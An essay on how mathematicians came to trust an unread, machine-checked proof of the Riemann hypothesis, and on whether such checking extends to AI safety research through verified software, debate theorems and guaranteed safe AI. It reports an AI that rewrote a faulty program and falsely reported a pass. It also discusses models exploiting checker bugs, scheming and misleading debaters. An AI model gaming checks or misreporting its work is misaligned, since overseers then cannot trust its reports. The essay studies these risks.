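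Mathematicians often find mistakes when a theorem leads to something absurd. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July looked suspicious at once because it contradicted extensive testing. A mistake in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be harder to notice this way, because nearly everyone already believed the hypothesis and thousands of published results assume it. If the hypothesis is true, using it will never lead to a contradiction, even if the proof is invalid. Only the checkers, or people who eventually follow the argument, could reveal the mistake.

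### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers had this argument about the four-colour theorem. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and grasp all of it. The 1976 proof wasn't surveyable, because nobody could go through the computer's part by hand. Tymoczko concluded that accepting it meant relying partly on an experiment, in which a machine had produced a certain output, and therefore changing what "proof" means.

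Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, a genius who begins by publishing ordinary proofs. Later, Simon writes that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself. The other Martians trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was the same kind of justification. We may have better grounds for trusting the computer, but in both cases we accept a theorem on authority.

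Mathematicians accepted the Lean code rather than Alpöge's note, which was close to "Simon says". Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the code using a program by a different author, whereas Simon's word has to be taken on trust. The result is still an experiment in Tymoczko's sense, because it could be wrong if the hardware or the compilers failed in a very specific way. But long proofs checked by hand carry a similar risk, since a reader of the 1,221-page quasithin paper has to trust that their attention never lapsed.

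Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof only to find out whether it is correct, and that a proof they cannot survey is still a proof. He held that a new way of checking proofs does not change what a proof is. His view fits the Lean case better than Tymoczko's, because the kernel checks every step of a complete formal proof. But surveying a proof also gave mathematicians an idea of why the theorem is true, and Tymoczko's complaint has more force when applied to that loss.

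Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which criticized plans to verify computer programs with formal proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues discuss its proof, simplify it, generalize it and use it, and find errors as they do. They thought nobody would do this for a long, dull machine proof. They imagined a programmer who returns after several hours to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED", which they thought should give the programmer no real confidence.

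Alpöge's proof is more than 800 times as long, but people still worked on it together, comparing files, writing guides and drawing maps. In the first two days, most of this work went into the statement and the checkers, which people can reuse for any later proof. De Millo and his colleagues were right that hardly anyone would read such a proof as it stood, but they underestimated how much confidence people could have in it without reading it, once the same small programs had checked thousands of other proofs and a community had spent years looking for faults in those programs. The simplifying they valued has also started, though Claude has done much of it so far.

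### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, attributed the reaction to the four-colour theorem to a desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He thought doubt had little to do with it. He held that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that theorems are one way of doing so.

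In the 1970s, Thurston quickly proved many of the main results on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years, other mathematicians had almost abandoned the subject, because they thought he was leaving little to prove and his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. He learned from this. When he later made great progress on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into lectures, notes and shared methods, and that field grew.

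Tao (2026) described a similar danger on Mastodon on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He wrote that whether fluids can blow up has little practical importance, because engineers and weather forecasters already know what their models can do. In his view, the question is valuable because working on it could lead to further progress, and an AI-generated solution might answer it but spoil it as a source of new ideas. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, made the point more generally in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark because doing so pursues the proxy at the expense of the goal.

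The next day, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether AI answers at the frontier would leave mathematics "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. In late November, the Riemann hypothesis was not solved in the sense that matters most to the medallists. Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. He put a readable proof about the Euler equations first, a Navier–Stokes proof with a rough paper and a clear general strategy second, and the Riemann proof last. Aaronson, who was much more enthusiastic about the release, agreed that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, and expected this to take years.

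Each side in this dispute can accept what the other values, because a person can be sure that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. It is harder to say how much people can do with a theorem that they trust but don't understand, and the answer depends on what they want to use it for.

People can use the theorem without understanding its proof. For example, volunteers used it to prove Robin's inequality, which states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. (At 5,040 the divisors add up to 19,344, slightly above the limit of about 19,237.) Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody had already formalized this equivalence, so the volunteers joined it to Alpöge's proof, and within two days the comparator had passed a complete proof of the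 inequality.

A number theorist who wants to use the method to extend the result to Dedekind zeta functions needs to know which steps would still work. To find out, they have to understand the theta lifts or ask an AI system that can work with them. Lean helps by letting people study one part of the proof at a time. Volunteers have checked the later stages separately, with the upper limit as an explicit assumption, so a reader can learn those stages without first mastering the Langlands program. This makes the proof easier to explore, but it doesn't explain the part that was new.

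In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people in October to use AI to explore old and new arguments against Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1. A proof that none exist had just appeared, so the exercise was about how different arguments fit together. Tao said he wanted AI to enhance human understanding, not substitute for it. Work on the Riemann proof since 20 November has gone partly in this direction. Sernau's readable edition and Rubinstein's guide both used AI to explain the proof, though neither is yet a complete explanation.

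### Trusting a checker and trusting colleagues

Mathematicians have long used theorems whose proofs they have not read. They used the classification of finite simple groups even while part of its proof was missing. A number theorist who cites a paper usually relies on its author, a referee or two, and whoever wrote the work it cites. So it would be unfair to compare the Lean proof with an ideal in which every reader checks every step.

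In one respect the Lean proof asks for less trust than an ordinary paper would. It draws on a large part of the number theory of the last 50 years. A written version would have cited those results, and very few readers would have checked them all. Lean does not accept citations, so the code has to prove every one of them, which is the main reason it was so long. A reader who trusts the checkers does not have to trust any of those older papers. Nor does it matter what they think of Alpöge's motives, which some people questioned because he announced the proof the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. (He calls the cynical interpretation false.)

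Mathematicians who rely on an unread paper ordinarily assume that at least one person has understood it, but this proof lacks that assurance. David Holmes, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that authorship traditionally combines having the idea, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer further questions. The checkers can stand in for the author on mistakes, but they cannot answer questions about the ideas. Tao took some comfort that this proof at least has a human author to talk to. But Alpöge has written that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so some questions will have to go to Claude for now.

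## Whether machine checking carries over to other superhuman research

Mathematicians now rely on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody fully understands, because small programs have checked every step. AI systems are also taking on research in other fields, including how to make later AI systems safe, and people may become unable to follow much of it. Programs can check some of that work, but probably not the parts that matter most for safety. Checking works in mathematics because of four conditions that other research often doesn't meet.

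### What made checking work

- People can state the claim exactly. The Riemann hypothesis takes up a few lines of Lean.
- The statement is far easier to judge than the proof. A number theorist can read those few lines in minutes, while the first proof had 17 million.
- A small trusted program can check the proof. People using AI have found bugs in Lean's kernel, but it is small enough to repair and to compare with other kernels.
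- The truth of the statement is what the user needs. To apply the Riemann hypothesis, it is enough to know that it is true.

Mathematics doesn't always meet these conditions either. The classification of finite simple groups needs 5,600 lines of definitions, and a reader who wants to learn a new method needs more than a true theorem. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026), a LessWrong essay by people who work on verified software, points out that a Lean proof using the axiom of choice can establish that something exists without providing a way to compute it. Such a proof is valid but useless to a programmer who wants an algorithm.

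Other kinds of research meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Result | Exact claim? | Statement easier to judge than the argument? | Small program can check it? | Is its truth enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program meets its specification | Yes | Usually | Yes | Only if the hardware and surroundings behave as assumed |
| An attack breaks a cipher | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running the attack | Yes |
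| A theorem about supervising AI | Yes | Yes, for experts | Yes | No, because real AI systems may not fit its assumptions |
| A trained AI model is safe | No | No | No | It would be, if anyone could establish it |

### Verified software

Formal verification of software means proving that a program meets a specification, a precise description of what it should do. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann cites DARPA's HACMS programme as an earlier success. HACMS put verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers. Verifying larger systems used to take too much work, but AI agents could change that.

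It is easy to leave something out of a specification. For example, a sorting program should put its output in increasing order, and this one provably does:

```lean
def lazySort (xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem lazySort_sorted (xs : List ℕ) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be sorted, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. A proper specification would also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Anyone who knows about sorting would notice the omission, but the specification of a web browser is much longer, and a missing requirement could go unnoticed.

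An AI agent can also prove something about the wrong program. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* describes an early version of Google's Gemini that was given a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported a pass. Somebody has to confirm that the program in the proof is the one people will run.

Even then, the program runs on a physical machine. In an attack called Rowhammer, repeated access to one part of a memory chip changes data stored nearby, which a proof about the program would normally assume cannot happen. A theorem could also describe the chip, but its statement would then be much longer and people would have more to check. So making a theorem cover more of what users need often makes it harder to judge.

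In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. If verification had removed all of the software risk but no other risk, the failure rate would have fallen from about 50% to 40%. People still have to judge the specification and everything outside the program.

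### Breaking a cipher

Suppose an AI system claims to have found a way to recover the secret key of a widely used cipher. A short program can test this, even if nobody understands why the attack works. It chooses a random key, encrypts some text, gives the attack only what a real attacker would have, and compares the answer with the key. If the key has 128 bits, a random guess has about one chance in 3 × 10^38 of being right, so a single success is very strong evidence that the attack works.

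People still have to check that the test uses the real cipher and that the attack cannot read the key from the computer's memory. Both checks are easy compared with following new cryptography. In this respect an attack is even better suited to machine checking than a theorem, because it doesn't need a proof.

But some attacks are too slow to run. Trying every 128-bit key takes up to 2^128 steps. An attack that needs 2^100 steps is about 268 million times faster, but at a billion steps a second it would still take about 40 trillion years. Cryptographers can run such an attack on a weakened cipher, perhaps one with a shorter key, but must then judge whether the result extends to the full version. A formal proof can settle this if the analysis is rigorous, but many attacks rely on unproved assumptions.

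Showing that a cipher is secure is also much harder than showing that it is broken, because if one attack fails, another may succeed. Security proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. Lean can check that the cipher is secure under that assumption, but people have to decide whether to believe the assumption.

### A theorem about AI debate

The same thing happens with theorems about how to supervise AI. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue over a question and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped an honest debater could expose a dishonest one.

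Suppose the answer depends on a million small judgements, such as whether each passage in a set of medical studies supports using a drug. One debater writes down all the judgements and the conclusion that follows from them. The other picks one to dispute, and the judge examines only that one. If a false judgement changes the conclusion, an honest opponent can point it out.

Since people often disagree about such judgements, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives each one a probability, such as a 70% chance that a person would answer yes. It also requires that if every probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε, for some fixed number K. With K = 5, changing every probability by one percentage point changes the final answer's probability by at most five points. When the debaters dispute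 a probability, the judge can estimate it by sampling that judgement repeatedly. A larger K requires more accurate estimates, and doubling the accuracy takes about four times as many samples.

Under these conditions, they proved that debate can give the right answer even when the debaters and the judge all have limited computing power. Irving then formalized the main result in Lean. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, posted on the Lean community's board, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and said formalizing it was a fun exercise that also taught him the differences between Lean 3 and Lean 4.

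The repository, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists how the Lean theorem differs from the one in the paper. The Lean version measures time only by counting requests for judgements and leaves out the paper's limit on memory. It also requires the sensitivity condition only for changes from a specific set of probabilities, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. An expert can easily compare the two versions, so the theorem meets the conditions about exactness, ease of judging and machine checking.

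But the theorem cannot establish whether debate will work on real AI systems, which is what someone using it wants to know. One of the debaters must play the honest strategy, and *How to Avoid Debate* points out that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able models, one of them truthful. The human judgements also have to be good, because debate is only an efficient way to find the answer that a very long series of them would produce.

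A dishonest debater may also present an argument whose flaw is too well hidden for the honest debater to find with the computing power available. Brown-Cohen and Irving mitigate this with a new protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but their result requires the argument to be stable in a certain sense. Lean can check their mathematics too, but people would have to test by experiment whether real arguments about AI safety are stable in that way.

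### A claim that a trained model is safe

Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which explains why it is so hard to check research on the safety of AI models. The paper, from Britain's AI Security Institute, discusses a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. It argues that even without deliberate sabotage, the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

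They focus on scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody knows how to turn this into an exact statement about the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers also can't test an advanced model directly by giving it a real chance to do serious harm. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and signals from inside the model. They then have to judge how much this evidence reveals about the model's behaviour after release.

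Such judgements can go wrong in ways that reviewers do not expect. For example, an agent designing a test might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A human researcher would probably not make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

Combining the results of many studies is also hard. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and researchers run ten tests, each of which a safe model always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer. Now suppose all ten tests depend on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, in which case every model passes. A model that passes all ten then has about a 9% chance of being a schemer. In this invented example, one doubtful assumption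 makes the real risk about 90 times as high as the calculated one, even though every test result is reported correctly.

In most research, later work exposes such mistakes. Here, people might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Researchers might avoid this by proving something about the trained network itself. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, physicist Max Tegmark described a hopeful approach, using what he called a toy example. An automated tool analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers and wrote out its method as ordinary code. The researchers could then prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. For a large model, researchers would need to extract a huge amount of code and show that it behaves like the network, and they would still have to define "safe".

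Others have tried to prove facts about networks without first extracting code. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong essay, calls this approach a nonstarter. In Compact Proofs, a project the essay discusses, the resources needed for proofs grew so quickly with network size, even for toy networks, that such proofs would be impractical for leading models. AI might reduce the resources needed, but it would not supply the missing definition of safety.

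### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to get safety guarantees without understanding the AI model. Their plan has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

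This could work well for an AI system that controls a machine. Suppose x measures how far a power grid is from its proper state, and a neural network adjusts the grid every second. If someone can prove that each adjustment reduces the size of x by at least 10%, then x will be below 1% of its starting value after 44 seconds. The network could be far too complicated for anyone to follow, but the proof only has to cover its effect on x. A quantity that provably shrinks like this is an example of a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system is stable. Ammann hopes AI can find such functions for complicated systems, which is difficult, while a small program checks them, which is easier.

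The specification can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out completely. A monitor could also hand control to a simpler backup system when needed, with a proof that covers the whole arrangement. People would have to judge whether the world model matches the real grid, but they would not have to trust the network or the AI that found the proof.

By 2026, supporters also had a narrower argument about how people train and use AI systems. De Moura's slides for a Stanford symposium, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), describe Lean's kernel as AI safety infrastructure. AI systems in training look for shortcuts to their rewards, so the program that grades them has to be very hard to fool. Dalrymple makes a similar point in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). An agent can pass a set of tests with code that works only on those tests, but a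 proof has to cover every case. Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends that people check the question and leave checking the answer to the verifier.

This argument holds up well for work that people can formalize. A reliable kernel lets them use an AI system without trusting it. The summer's kernel bugs are a reason to improve the checkers, as their developers have done, not to drop the idea. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* warns that AI models will prove falsehoods if training rewards them for fooling a checker. Its writers still work on verified software, and they see better specifications and stronger proof checkers as the way forward.

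### What became of the British programme

The main programme built on guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple set up at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

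In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its search for a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the programme needed, and thought ARIA would probably not select a team. The programme moved £18 million from this work into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main focus.

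Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, had earlier suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections used by power grids and water systems.

ARIA abandoned its original plan without ever testing it in full, and not because anyone had shown that the proofs were impossible. The change is therefore little evidence about whether the plan could have worked. The new focus suits machine checking much better, because the behaviour of a firewall is far easier to specify than the effects of a powerful AI system on the world, and attackers can test the result. The programme now funds teams to do that testing as well as teams to build verified systems.

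### How much of the world can a proof cover?

Dickson's main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that proofs are about symbols, while people want guarantees about physical events. One of his examples is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that to prove a new DNA sequence harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. They would also need extremely detailed data about the body at the start of the simulation. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations simulated 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

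A reader commented on Dickson's essay that supporters had proposed something narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The correction is fair, because a program can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences without simulating anybody. But a new pathogen may not be on the list, so the narrower proof guarantees less than users want. As with the description of the memory chip, people often cannot have both a simple statement and a broad guarantee.

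Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. Anyone can recheck a Lean file, but checking for a hidden change in a circuit requires physical inspection. Users of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers can't even inspect the machine.

Dickson did not expect AI to solve these problems in time. He accepted that AI would help with writing proofs, and AI agents have since become extremely good at it, but he thought that modelling the world and writing specifications would remain difficult. People still have to judge both. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

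### Why success in mathematics is weak evidence

AI systems able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might also be good at judging the safety of AI, but their success in formal mathematics would be little evidence of it. They succeed there partly because Lean rejects failed attempts, which lets an agent keep trying until a proof passes. On AutoformBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved hardly any tasks when it could not test and revise its proofs. Without a checker, people would also receive all the wrong attempts, with no easy way to pick out the right ones.

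The ShadowBench results showed that agents also do much worse at writing statements with the right meaning, the part of formalization that Lean cannot check. If an ability that a checker rewards does not fully carry over to a related task in the same field, it would be unwise to assume that it carries over to AI safety research.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI safety, is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He calls work that they can evaluate in neither way "conceptual research". The term has nothing to do with how original the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

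He suggests doing a lot of checkable safety research first and using it to help automate the rest. That seems sensible. Verified software, for example, could make it harder for an AI system to escape from a test. But at some point people would still have to judge conceptual research by AI systems, and a record of correct proofs would not show that those judgements were right.

Recent tests support this caution. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The research organisation METR published tests in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's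 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is improving quickly, so these failures may not last, but success will be harder to recognise because people have to judge it without a checker.

Narayanan argued in September that AI can take over any task people understand well enough to specify, while people do the tasks in between that are hard to formalize. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to supervise. The bottleneck would help only if people did those tasks well, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt. They expect training that rewards human approval to leave behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. An AI system trained against a proof checker could likewise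 learn to exploit the checker's bugs, but developers can repair its kernel much more easily than human judgement.

### What evidence would be stronger

Some people hope that training AI on more checkable tasks will also make it good at uncheckable ones. AI models already write well, for example, although no program can verify good writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can recognise good writing quite reliably, so their feedback works as a training signal. Human feedback is much less reliable for a difficult safety assessment.

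Several proposed experiments would give better evidence than a machine-checked proof of another famous theorem. In one, non-experts would use AI help to judge work that normally only experts can evaluate. Researchers would know the experts' verdict, so they could measure whether a method such as debate brought the non-experts closer to it. The experiment would be most informative if some of the AI systems were trying to mislead the non-experts.

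In another experiment, researchers would give an agent notes from partway through a real project that people completed after the agent's training data ended. They could then compare the agent's decisions with what the human researchers did and learned. This would test whether an agent can choose a good direction when no program can check its choice.

In a further experiment, one team would use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would use AI to look for them. The organisers would know every planted error, so they could record which kinds the second team missed. Some papers should share a doubtful assumption, because a reviewer who checks each paper separately could miss it.

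All these tests use questions people can already answer, so researchers would still have to extend the results to questions people can't answer. People also came to trust Lean's kernels on theorems mathematicians already knew, long before anyone used them on the Riemann hypothesis. But a kernel applies the same rules to familiar and unfamiliar proofs, whereas nobody yet knows whether an AI system that judges well on questions people can answer will judge equally well on harder ones.
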